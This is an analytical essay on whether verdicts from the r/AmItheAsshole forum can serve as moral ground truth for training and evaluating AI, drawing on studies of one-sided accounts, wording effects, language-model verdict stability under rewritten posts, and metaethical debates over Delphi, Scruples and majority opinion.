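Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, collected people's accounts of times when someone had angered them and times when they had angered someone else. Narrators who had caused the anger generally gave understandable reasons for what they did and usually treated it as a single incident that was now over. Those who had been angry tended to describe the other person's conduct as arbitrary or incomprehensible and to place it in a long history of harm and grievance.

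Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some quarrels start because of this difference. One person silently puts up with several provocations before responding to the last. The other notices only that last provocation and sees the response as an overreaction.

The victim and perpetrator accounts described different incidents, so people may have picked more serious ones when they wrote as victims. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) removed this difference in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories* by having participants read the same story while identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator, then retell it in their own words. Both groups distorted the story to about the same extent, and more than a control group did, especially by omitting facts that didn't suit them. Those who identified with the perpetrator added to the mitigating circumstances and left out facts that showed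 how serious the offense was. Those who identified with the victim focused on its seriousness and played down the perpetrator's good actions. In one of the three studies, the researchers told some participants to be as accurate as possible, and role-based distortion appeared in that study too.

These participants had nothing personal at stake. Posters do, which could make their accounts more distorted, but many also want an honest answer, so they have some reason to be fair. Posters are also often both perpetrator and victim. Someone who asks "AITA for yelling at my roommate?" is the perpetrator of the yelling and the victim of whatever the roommate did first.

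An incomplete account is not necessarily dishonest. People ordinarily select and omit details to suit an audience and produce an effect, and this can change what they later remember (Tversky and Marsh, 2000, *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories*). A poster who has already complained to friends may sincerely remember the version those friends heard.

A single piece of background can change how much people blame someone. *Who's to Blame?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments by a researcher named Gill in which participants read about James, an office bully. Those who also read how James had become so mean blamed him less and were less likely to endorse spiteful revenge, such as destroying his laptop, but they were just as willing to pressure him to behave better. The forum's codes record only blame, so this background could change the verdict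 on James even if readers still agreed about what he should do next.

### One morning, told twice

In an invented conflict, Helen drives her coworker Martin to work. On Tuesday she leaves without him, he misses a presentation, and they argue.

Martin's post begins by saying that his daughter was sick that morning. He texted Helen at 7:25 to say that he would be ten minutes late. When he came down at 7:40, she had "abandoned" him, although he pays for half the fuel. He asks whether he was wrong to be angry with her.

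Helen's post begins a year earlier. Martin has kept her waiting about twice a week, and last month her manager gave her a written warning for lateness. She then told Martin she couldn't be late again. On Tuesday she waited five minutes past the agreed time and "left for work". She asks whether she was wrong to go without him.

| Fact | Martin's post | Helen's post |
|---|---|---|
| Martin was often late | Left out | Comes first |
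| Helen had a written warning | Left out, because he doesn't know | Included |
| Helen told him she couldn't be late again | Left out | Included |
| Martin's daughter was sick | Comes first | Left out, because she doesn't know |
| Martin texted at 7:25 | Included | Left out |
| Martin pays for half the fuel | Included | Left out |
| Whether Helen read the text before leaving | Left out, because he doesn't know | Left out |

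Neither post contains a false statement, and many readers would answer NTA to both. Those readers would be blaming opposite people, though their moral standards need not have changed.

The verdicts on what happened Tuesday morning would be consistent if one poster got NTA and the other YTA, or if both got NAH or both got ESH. To reach consistent verdicts, a reader would need the facts in both posts, and would also need to know whether Helen had made clear that she would leave without him and whether she had read his text before she left. If she had warned him plainly and hadn't seen the text, a reader could reasonably blame nobody. If she had only complained vaguely about being late, then read the text and driven off without replying, most readers would probably blame her, or both of them given his record.

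The order could still matter even if both posts contained every fact in the table. Martin could open with his sick daughter and mention a year of lateness in half a sentence near the end. The forum asks posters to give both sides, but a weak version of the other side may hurt that side more than leaving it out. In the four experiments of *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002), people heard two sides of a dispute. A case that weakly supported one side when judged alone often increased their confidence in the other side, especially after a strong opening case. If forum readers react the same way, Martin could gain by adding "she says I'm sometimes late" to an otherwise persuasive post.

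### Wording and verdicts in real posts

Laboratory experiments suggest that wording can shift blame even when the facts stay the same. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment by Niemi and Young, who gave participants invented reports of a rape. In some reports, the victim was the grammatical subject of about 75% of the sentences, and in others the perpetrator was. Participants were more likely to assign some responsibility to the victim when the victim was the subject of most sentences.

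Earlier experiments had linked the passive voice, as in "X was threatened by Y", to more blame for the victim. In *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021) looked for similar patterns in 22,795 forum posts with a YTA or NTA verdict. They expected posters who described themselves in the passive to receive YTA more often, but found the reverse. The poster was the subject of 45.8% of the passive constructions in NTA posts, compared with 37.4% in YTA posts.

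The events themselves probably explain much of this. One poster wrote "I was removed from the bridal party" because a friend had removed her. Readers who take her side may be reacting to what the friend did rather than to the grammar. The experiments kept the events the same and changed only the wording, but on the forum both the events and the wording differ from post to post.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often the poster was the agent (the one who acts) or the patient (the one acted upon). Posters made up 50.2% of the agents in YTA posts and 48.2% in NTA posts. They made up 23.2% and 23.8% of the patients, respectively. These differences are statistically significant because the collection is large, but they help little in predicting the verdict. A classifier given only the length of each post had an F1 score of 0.55. Adding agents and patients raised it to 0.56, while adding the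 passive voice lowered it to 0.54.

In *Author as Character and Narrator*, Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the poster's role as a character in the story from their role as its narrator. They analyzed 38,060 posts of at least 500 words, measuring the character's age, gender and control over events, among other things, and the narrator's tone and vocabulary. Posters judged YTA used more words that express thought or qualification, such as "think", "feel", "but" and "if". Those judged NTA wrote more concretely, mentioned family more and used "I" more.

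Giorgi and colleagues measure these differences with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For words about thinking and knowing, *d* is 0.22. If usage followed a bell curve, a random YTA post would have a higher proportion of these words than a random NTA post about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

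The single word most strongly associated with YTA was "edit" (*d* = 0.24), probably because criticism leads posters to add edits. A poster who already feels guilty may also explain and qualify more, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge about self-blame. These correlations could appear if wording influences readers, if conduct influences both the wording and the verdict, or if early comments influence the wording.

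The studies also disagree. *The blame game* links greater agency by the poster to about twice the odds of blame, whereas Giorgi and colleagues associate it with NTA. Differences in how agency is measured may explain part of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues count "I" as an agent even in "I don't want my fiance to take care these freeloaders", while Giorgi and colleagues use a verb list that separates decisive verbs like "decide" from weaker ones like "need". Negative sentiment is also associated with more blame in *The blame game* but with less in Giorgi and colleagues' study. This research offers little support for advice on how to word a story to avoid blame.

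Giorgi and colleagues call many of their explanations conjecture. They say a better test would be to change the verbs in a post to shift power between the characters, then have people judge it again.

### Rewriting posts for language models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a larger test of this kind, but with language models as the judges. They started with 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, each at least 1,000 characters long. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rewrote every post in 11 ways, which form three families:

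- Three surface edits remove a minor sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Two changes of point of view remove the forum's language. One keeps the story in the first person and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the other retells it in the third person about "the main person".
- Six persuasion cues add a short remark meant to make the narrator look worse or better.

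Four other models then gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewrites. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted a flip whenever a verdict differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original. The "repeated original" column shows how often those three verdicts were not identical.

| Model | Repeated original | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
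| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they change verdicts about as often as the models' ordinary inconsistency does. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the inconsistency rate counts any disagreement among three answers to the same text, while each rewrite gets only one answer. A single new answer to the original would differ from the most common one only about one-third to two-thirds as often as the first column suggests.

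Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Of the verdicts that flipped, 55% changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all, which is about 13% of all verdicts on these rewrites. The rest moved between codes on the same side, for example from YTA to ESH, which both blame the narrator. More flips went toward blaming the narrator (1,852) than toward clearing the narrator (1,254).

The 24.3% combines the effects of a new narrative voice, the loss of the forum's language and a new set of answers, so "point of view" is a misleading name for part of this result. Even the version that stayed in the first person flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. In one example, the rewrite changed "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The models also received a different prompt with each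 version, and the answer YTA became "at fault" or an equivalent. A model may be less likely to call someone an asshole than to say that the person was at fault.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a comparison that depends less on the labels. A model rewrites a post about "Person A", with instructions to keep every material fact. A separate prompt checks whether the answers to the two versions assign fault for the same act in the same way. A sympathetic opening in one answer doesn't count as a difference if both answers say the act was wrong.

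### When a defense backfires

The persuasion cues flipped only slightly more verdicts than the surface edits did, but the three cues meant to increase the narrator's blame mostly flipped verdicts in that direction. These cues were an expression of guilt, an admission that this had happened before, and a remark that other people thought the narrator was wrong. Together they caused 1,931 flips toward blame and 601 away from it. The remark about other people's disapproval had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

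The other three cues were meant to help the narrator, by denying any wrongdoing, reporting other people's support or saying that the other party often behaved badly. They flipped 938 verdicts in the narrator's favor but 1,404 toward blame. When the models judged unchanged posts again, few verdicts flipped, and those went about equally in both directions.

In one post, a man made tea for his girlfriend, who often became very anxious after drinking caffeine. When she asked for Earl Grey, he asked if she was sure and tried to change her mind, and she felt judged. Given the original post, three of the four models blamed nobody and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. The rewrite replaced his closing question, whether he was the asshole, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

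Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as a reason for suspicion. The finding that weak arguments can strengthen the opposing side is a human parallel. But the rewrites often did more than add confidence. Gemini had instructions to remove statements that contradicted the new one, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Whether someone regrets shouting is relevant, so a judge who becomes harsher after that deletion may be reacting to the missing fact rather than to rhetoric. An admission that something has happened before could also be new evidence, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva recognize.

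Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable under all these rewrites, and those that blamed nobody or everybody were the least. (The paper gives flip rates of 8.9% for NTA, 29.8% for YTA, 50.6% for ESH and 54.0% for NAH. With NTA at 55.6% of the original verdicts, these would imply an overall rate of at least 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%, so only the order seems safe to use.)

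### How the question is put

How a model is asked for a verdict can change its answer as much as the story does. The 67.6% agreement between structured prompts comes from a separate sample of 1,200 texts, most of them rewrites. On the 100 unaltered posts in that sample, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of answers. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers usually put a model's standing instructions, flipped 22.5%.

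The verdicts changed most when the models received only the story, with no request for a code. About 55% differed from the original verdicts. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict. A smaller model sorted these replies into the five codes, and in a check it agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time. It was much more reliable at identifying whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is more trustworthy than the 55% figure. Many people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot write in this open form, so a benchmark that requires a code could be a poor guide to the replies they will get.

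Reasoning at length before answering made the models' verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts 67.8% of the time without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for its ordinary model.

No human gave a verdict on any of the rewritten posts. If people changed their minds about the man with the tea as often as the models did, the models' flips would look like an ordinary response to tone or remorse. Otherwise, they would be a weakness of the models. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. But one saw unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they had only one flagged rewrite in common. Small changes by Gemini may therefore have caused some of the flips.

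The study also provides little evidence about the distortion that Stillwell and Baumeister found most often, because Gemini could remove only a sentence of background, never an important action or outcome. Helen's written warning would have stayed in every version of her post, and no rewrite would have added it to Martin's.

### Judging the story as told

One defense of the forum's labels is that a verdict is a conditional claim: if events happened as the poster describes, the poster was or wasn't at fault. On this reading, the NTA verdicts for Martin and Helen are both correct, because they are judgments of different stories.

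A more ambitious defense is that commenters can see past a one-sided account. They know the narrator is involved, and they can answer INFO when something is missing. They clearly don't accept every account at face value, since they blame a sizable minority of posters. In a personal blog post, *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*, Michet observes that readers of such stories enjoy speculating about what the narrator has left unsaid.

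Experimental evidence suggests that people don't discount one-sided accounts enough. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave some participants the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and gave others, called jurors, the arguments for both. Participants then predicted how many jurors would favor the plaintiff. Those who had seen only one side overestimated its support. They were also more confident but generally less accurate than people who had seen both sides. The forum's regulars may do better, because they have practice with self-serving stories, but the experiment gives no reason to assume they fully correct for what a narrator leaves out.

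Even a reader who corrects perfectly for the poster's bias can't recover a fact the poster left out. Suppose 100 posts read equally well for the poster, but 30 of them omit something that would reverse the verdict. An ideal reader who knew this rate would be 70% confident that each poster was in the right and would answer NTA to all 100, because nothing in the text shows which 30 are incomplete. Every label would fit the story as written, but 30 would be wrong about what happened. Answering YTA to all 100 instead would give the wrong verdict to the 70 posters who told the whole story.

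INFO can help when the poster knows the missing fact and is willing to share it. A commenter could ask Martin whether he is often late, but he can't say whether Helen read his text, and he may not know about her written warning. Commenters rarely use INFO. When a poster answers a question, the answer may be in a comment or a later edit, which a dataset of original posts leaves out. The label then reflects facts missing from the model's input, so even the conditional reading fails for that item.

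The conditional reading works better for omitted facts than for word choice. "If Helen left without warning, she was wrong" should stay true whether Martin writes "left" or "abandoned". If that word alone changes readers' verdicts, the label depends on his prose as well as the facts he reports, which makes it weaker evidence of a general rule about giving coworkers a lift. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking forum members to judge different wordings of the same post.

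A verdict conditional on the narrator's account is enough for predicting how the forum will react to a text, or for comparing a model's judgment of the text with the readers' judgment. The two-sided sycophancy test even relies on the difference between the parties' accounts.

The conditional reading doesn't support conclusions about the people in the stories, such as how often posters were really at fault. It also gives little support for training a personal adviser on the verdicts. If Martin and Helen each described Tuesday morning to the same chatbot, it could tell both of them that they had done nothing wrong and match the forum's verdict each time. Before advising either one about an apology, it would need to ask Martin how often he is late and Helen whether she had read his text.

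## Can the forum's verdict count as moral ground truth?

Suppose the forum's members had read both Martin's post and Helen's, and most of them still blamed Helen for driving off. The story would no longer be one-sided, but the majority's opinion wouldn't by itself make Helen wrong. To conclude that she was wrong, a researcher needs a further premise that connects majority opinion with moral truth. Some researchers say they never draw that conclusion and so don't need the premise. Others argue for such a premise, and critics doubt that any version holds.

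### Labels as a record of opinion

Lourie and colleagues say that people have to decide which norms to build into AI systems, while the systems have to predict the norms of the communities they operate in. They intend Scruples to help only with prediction. Its ethics statement warns that "one community's norms may be inappropriate when applied to another" and urges practitioners to consider the norms of their own users before they deploy anything. On this view, a YTA label means that more commenters chose YTA than any other code. The label can still be mistaken, for instance if the program misread some comments, but a moral argument in the poster's defense doesn't show that it is.

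Lourie and colleagues define their task as predicting whom a given community would consider in the wrong, but their wording elsewhere is less careful. The task's name, "Who's in the wrong?", omits the community, and the paper's key to the labels reads "author is wrong" rather than "most commenters blamed the author". LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, quote a 2020 version of the Scruples paper that credits its short dilemmas with teaching models "basic ethical understanding". In the published conclusion, Lourie and colleagues write, more modestly, that models learn "to reproduce basic ethical judgments". Hendrycks and colleagues claimed more in their title, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, although the labels on the paper's long stories come from the members of one forum.

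Jiang and colleagues also present Delphi as descriptive, but its answers are normative in form. Given "killing a bear to please a child", it returned "It's wrong", with no indication of whose view that is.

Jiang and colleagues defend their work by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions by country since 1981 without endorsing them. But a survey reports what share of which population holds an opinion. A model trained on the forum could do the same by answering that about 70% of commenters would probably blame the poster. Users would then know that the answer describes commenters' opinions.

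*A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that no system of this kind can remain descriptive, because generating moral judgments creates and reinforces norms. This confuses what a statement means with the effect it has. A pollster who predicts that a town will condemn divorce isn't condemning it. But even a carefully worded report of the forum's opinion would influence people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to disapprove of an action if they believe most others avoid it, and some participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment changed their verdicts after seeing only a percentage.

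### Ordinary judgments as evidence

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples instead of giving it principles, partly because they thought the AI systems of the time couldn't apply abstract principles to complex situations. To judge "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", for instance, a system has to weigh a rule against lying and a rule against hurting loved ones. This reason is weaker now that chatbots routinely follow long written instructions.

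Their ethical reason still has merit. People disagree about general moral principles, and scientists who chose some for a machine would be imposing their own values. But choosing whose judgments to collect also imposes values, though less visibly. A model would probably learn different things from r/AmItheAsshole's verdicts than from a church congregation's.

The method comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgments of particular cases, looking for shared patterns, and stating these as principles that also cover new cases. He wanted to use only judgments from people who had nothing to gain or lose, had looked carefully into the facts, and had given everyone concerned a chance to speak. The forum's voters seldom have a stake in a stranger's quarrel, but they can't investigate it and they hear from only one party.

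By 1971 Rawls had concluded that general principles of justice must sometimes overrule popular opinion, because people can share prejudices as well as insights. He called the process of adjusting principles and judgments to each other "reflective equilibrium".

Jiang and colleagues accepted this amendment and applied a simple form of it. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and counted an error whenever Delphi denied a group a right. Delphi did so in 1.3% of cases, with the strongest bias against groups such as poor and homeless people. They then trained Delphi further on crowdworkers' answers to about 78,000 questions from the public demo, most of them about race, gender or other identities. The error rate fell to 0.68%.

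The correction was sensible, but it required a standard from outside the data, because nothing in the crowdworkers' original answers marks some of them as prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues treated the Declaration as correct without putting it to a vote. They likewise call genocide "unquestionably" wrong when reporting that Delphi found it "okay" if it creates jobs. No comparable document exists for checking the forum's verdicts on disputes between roommates or in-laws.

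Philosophers at the Australian National University use the forum as evidence for something other than moral ground truth. Nicholas Carroll argues for a wider idea of morality based on which questions people post, so his argument doesn't require the verdicts to be right. In a 2024 overview of the project, Xie and Chen write that the team does not want to build an AI that makes moral judgments.

Carroll's conclusion depends on posters seeing their questions as moral. But they asked whether they were assholes, and someone might wonder that after a clumsy remark at a party without thinking it raised a moral issue.

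### When a majority is likely to be right

Jiang and colleagues suggest that someone who believes in objective moral truth could treat people's judgments like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, where the average of many guesses is often closer than a single guess. *A Word on Machine Ethics* argues against this comparison using a similar example, a contest Francis Galton described in 1907 in which the average guess at an ox's weight came very close to the true weight. The paper points out that an ox has a single weight that people can verify, and calls it a "category error" to treat morality the same way.

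Even if moral questions have correct answers, averaging works only when people's mistakes largely cancel out. If thick glass makes everyone overestimate the number of marbles in a jar by about 200, the average of a thousand guesses will also be about 200 too high.

Verdicts aren't numbers, so a closer model is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If *n* voters (an odd number) answer independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right, then the majority is right with probability

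P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. With seven voters, close to the median of eight judgments per story in Scruples, the majority is right about 71% of the time. But if each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes it even less likely to be right.

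The theorem doesn't apply to the official verdict, because the bot takes that verdict from a single comment. It could apply to labels based on counting comments, if the five codes are first reduced to two sides, but the forum may not meet the theorem's other conditions.

One problem is that the judgments may not be independent, since later commenters can read what earlier ones wrote. In an extreme case, nine people judge for themselves and the next 92 copy the majority's verdict. The majority of all 101 is then right exactly as often as the majority of the nine, about 73% of the time.

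A more serious problem is that voters all read the same post, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 posts are complete, and each voter has a 75% chance of judging one of these correctly. The other 30 omit a decisive fact, which lowers the chance to 25%. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, as in the simple calculation, where the majority was right 98% of the time. But here the majority of 101 voters will almost always be right about the complete posts and almost always wrong about the others. It will therefore be right about only 70 of the 100 posts, and adding more voters would not help.

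The votes also can't show whether *p* is above one half. In the 135 dilemmas from Chen and colleagues' experiment, the larger side averaged 66% of the comment verdicts. Independent voters who are each right 66% of the time would tend to split this way, but so would voters who are each right 34% of the time. A researcher would need correct answers from another source to find out which kind of voter the forum has.

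### The case against learning ethics from verdicts

A majority can be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* notes that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma, and that a model trained on their judgments could acquire the same prejudices. The paper adds that many Americans once accepted justifications of slavery, and that later generations will probably find some of today's opinions just as indefensible. Most conflicts on the forum are far less serious, but opinions about them change too. A similar forum in 1950 might well have blamed a wife for keeping her job after the wedding.

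The critics' deeper objection is that moral views develop through argument and dissent. A model built from past judgments relies on a majority but gives people no way to contest the result, which the critics call "populism without democracy". The forum leaves more room for argument, since commenters give reasons and other readers can answer them. But the poster is not allowed to argue against the judgment, and the other party may never learn that the thread exists. Much of the exchange is also lost when a thread becomes a single label.

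The critics also argue that one dataset can't both describe moral opinion and guide conduct, because an accurate description should include conflicting judgments and a guide shouldn't contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that this is "philosophically mistaken". They say that a finished moral theory has to be consistent but the judgments it starts from don't have to be, and that philosophers regularly begin with conflicting intuitions.

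Someone working toward a consistent moral theory has to give up some judgments and explain why, but training a classifier involves no such step. If 60 commenters vote YTA and 40 vote NTA, a classifier trained on majority labels is trained to predict YTA, even if the 40 had better arguments.

LaCroix and Luccioni make the more radical claim that an ethics benchmark is impossible. A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones. Researchers who score a model's ethics therefore assume moral realism, the view that moral claims report facts and are true or false regardless of social convention. They also assume that people can discover these facts.

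Many philosophers reject moral realism. Non-cognitivists think "stealing is wrong" can't be true or false, and some see it as an expression of feeling. Error theorists think it is a claim, but that all such claims are false because there are no objective moral values.

This argument's standard is too strict for a benchmark. A test on the highway code has correct answers even though people invented the rules. In the same way, the forum's verdicts can be correct answers to questions about the forum's norms, whether or not moral realism is true. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves come close to this view when they recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and specify whose values they mean. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* describes a related criticism, that some attempts to train models ethically leave the encoded value systems unstated. The argument is strong against a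 score presented as a measure of how ethical a model is, but much weaker against one presented as a measure of agreement with r/AmItheAsshole.

LaCroix and Luccioni add that benchmarking ethics would be impossible even if moral realism were true, because no dataset can cover all the rare situations a system may encounter. That is a good reason not to infer from a high score that a model will behave well everywhere. But an incomplete test can still measure something, as a driving test does even though it leaves out most of what can happen on a road.

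They also object that moral dilemmas, including those in Scruples, have no right answer by design. This is true of the classic dilemmas in philosophy, but the "dilemmas" in Scruples are random pairs of actions, many of them easy to rank.

### The forum as a subculture

People often complain that the forum's members favor entitlement and cutting ties over obligation and forgiveness. If so, a model trained on their verdicts may reproduce this pattern.

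Some evidence fits the complaint. In Yudkin and colleagues' study, posters who hadn't done what someone close to them expected received less blame than average, and in Nguyen and colleagues' data, posts about family mostly ended in the poster's favor. But both results could also arise if relatives in these stories often made unreasonable demands.

Other findings suggest that obligation still matters to commenters. Nguyen and colleagues linked blame in family conflicts to words about loyalty, and Russo and colleagues found that commenters mentioned autonomy far less often than language models did. A community that cared mainly about autonomy would probably mention it more often.

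Kostiuk and colleagues cite Yudkin and colleagues as concluding that the forum largely aligns with US cultural values. That claim is stronger than the study's correlations justify, because the same correlations could occur even if the forum judged people who refuse to help their relatives noticeably more gently than other Americans do.

A more direct test would ask forum members and a representative sample to judge the same posts about refusing or leaving a relative. Verdicts alone can't settle the part of the complaint about forgiveness, because an NTA for a daughter who stopped speaking to her father clears her of blame but leaves open whether she should call him. To test that part, researchers would have to read the comments and count how often people recommend reconciliation in cases of similar seriousness.

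Clear evidence that the forum has a distinctive outlook would make it misleading to call its verdicts "shared human values". But it wouldn't prove the forum wrong, because a minority with unusual views can be right, as the first people to campaign against slavery were.

### What the word "asshole" judges

The word "asshole" refers to a person's attitude, such as contempt for others or indifference to other people's time, at least as much as to what the person did, so a verdict on the forum can be a judgment of someone's character or manners. A man may be entitled to refuse his brother a loan and still be an asshole if he laughs at him for asking. A tired father who forgets a promise to his daughter has done something wrong, but few people would call him an asshole if he apologizes at once.

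This can attach a label to the wrong act. Suppose the brother who refused the loan titles his post "AITA for not lending my brother money?" and gets YTA because he laughed. Scruples would record "not lending my brother money" as the action and mark the author as in the wrong. A model trained on such items could learn that people must lend money to relatives. If the forgetful father gets NTA, and a researcher translates this as "acceptable", as Russo and colleagues do, the label seems to mean that breaking promises is acceptable.

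The forum limits the problem by defining its codes in terms of who is at fault, and regular members know that "asshole" is partly a joke. But members may still be answering different questions. One might vote YTA because the refusal was wrong, another because the laughter was rude, and both votes count toward the same total. Researchers could measure the difference by asking the same readers whether the act was wrong and whether the person was an asshole.

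*A Word on Machine Ethics* found a similar mixture in Delphi, which answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first answer concerns health and the second concerns religious rules. The forum's question is narrower in one respect, since drinking soy milk despite an allergy would not by itself make someone an asshole.

### A radio panel and a philosophers' checklist

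Kostiuk and colleagues' Danish dataset draws on a different source of judgments, the radio program *Sara og Monopolet*, which has aired since 2003. The host reads out a listener's dilemma or invites the listener to explain it, and then the guests discuss it. The producers generally try to vary the guests' gender, age, occupation and home region.

The panel gives advice instead of assigning blame. The woman whose partner kept meeting his former girlfriend ended her account by asking, "What should I do?" A panel could tell her to say openly that the secrecy hurts her, and it wouldn't have to decide whether anyone is an asshole. In the dataset, the panel recommended an average of about 6.7 actions per dilemma and advised against 1.4.

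To score a model's advice, Kostiuk and colleagues match its suggestions with the panel's and average two measures:

- stated agreement = matches with the same recommendation / all suggestions from the model and the panel
- explicit agreement = matches with the same recommendation / all matches

The best model scored 0.57, and GPT-5 scored 0.52. These scores look low partly because the formula can give less than 1 even for perfect agreement. If a model and the panel gave identical lists of eight suggestions, and each suggestion matched only its copy in the other list, stated agreement would be 8/16, or 0.5, and explicit agreement would be 1, for an average of 0.75.

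The panel has some advantages as a standard. The guests appear under their own names, and when the listener takes part, the guests may learn facts that a written post would leave out. Nobody ranks their comments by upvotes. But they usually hear only one side, and they hear one another's opinions before they finish giving their own. The producers also have reason to choose entertaining dilemmas, and the panel awards a T-shirt for the most interesting one. Kostiuk and colleagues describe the reference answers as reflecting a broad consensus, but their method collects suggestions from a discussion and doesn't require the guests to agree.

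The program and the forum are likely to make different mistakes, since public figures on the radio may be too polite and anonymous commenters too harsh. If both judged the same dilemma and reached compatible conclusions, their agreement would be better evidence than another thousand votes from the forum.

Experts are another possible source. A model can do well on the philosophers' checklists in MoReBench without reaching a particular verdict. Zhu and Lazar report that 44% of these checklists didn't meet the benchmark's own requirement that they be general. Rewriting them to meet it raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Expert answers evidently need checking too, although it's easier to see what to correct in written criteria than in a bare YTA.

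### Realism, relativism and constructivism

Jiang and colleagues say their bottom-up method is compatible with any view about the nature of morality. That may be true of collecting judgments, but what those judgments are evidence of depends on which view is correct.

If moral realism is true, Helen either wronged Martin or she didn't, and votes can't change that. The forum's verdict is at most evidence, and its value depends on how accurate the forum is. A realist could test the forum on cases that almost nobody disputes, such as screaming at a waiter over a small mistake. But success there would be weak evidence of accuracy in difficult cases, where voters have less to guide them and may share the same bias. A realist also has to accept that a model can be right when it disagrees with 95% of the forum, so some of the answers that forum labels mark as errors might be correct.

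Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some group. Kostiuk and colleagues give an example from public transit, where small talk is normal in the United States but generally unwelcome in Denmark. For a relativist, the forum's verdicts could be very good evidence of what is wrong by the forum's standards. But Martin and Helen may never have heard of the forum, and their workplace or families may have other standards. The relativist would have to explain why the forum's standards should apply to them. Members can also misapply their own standards. If they believe that people should honor a clear warning but don't know that Helen gave one, their verdict may be wrong even by the forum's standards.

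Constructivists think that moral truth depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being well informed, impartial and willing to hear everyone affected. The forum meets some of these conditions, since most voters are strangers to the conflict and commenters give reasons that others can challenge. But one party is usually absent, the poster isn't allowed to argue back, and a joke can become the top comment. A constructivist would therefore have more confidence in a verdict that members still supported after reading Martin's and Helen's posts side by side and considering the best objections. The comments would help more with this than the vote tally, because they contain the reasons each side would have to answer.
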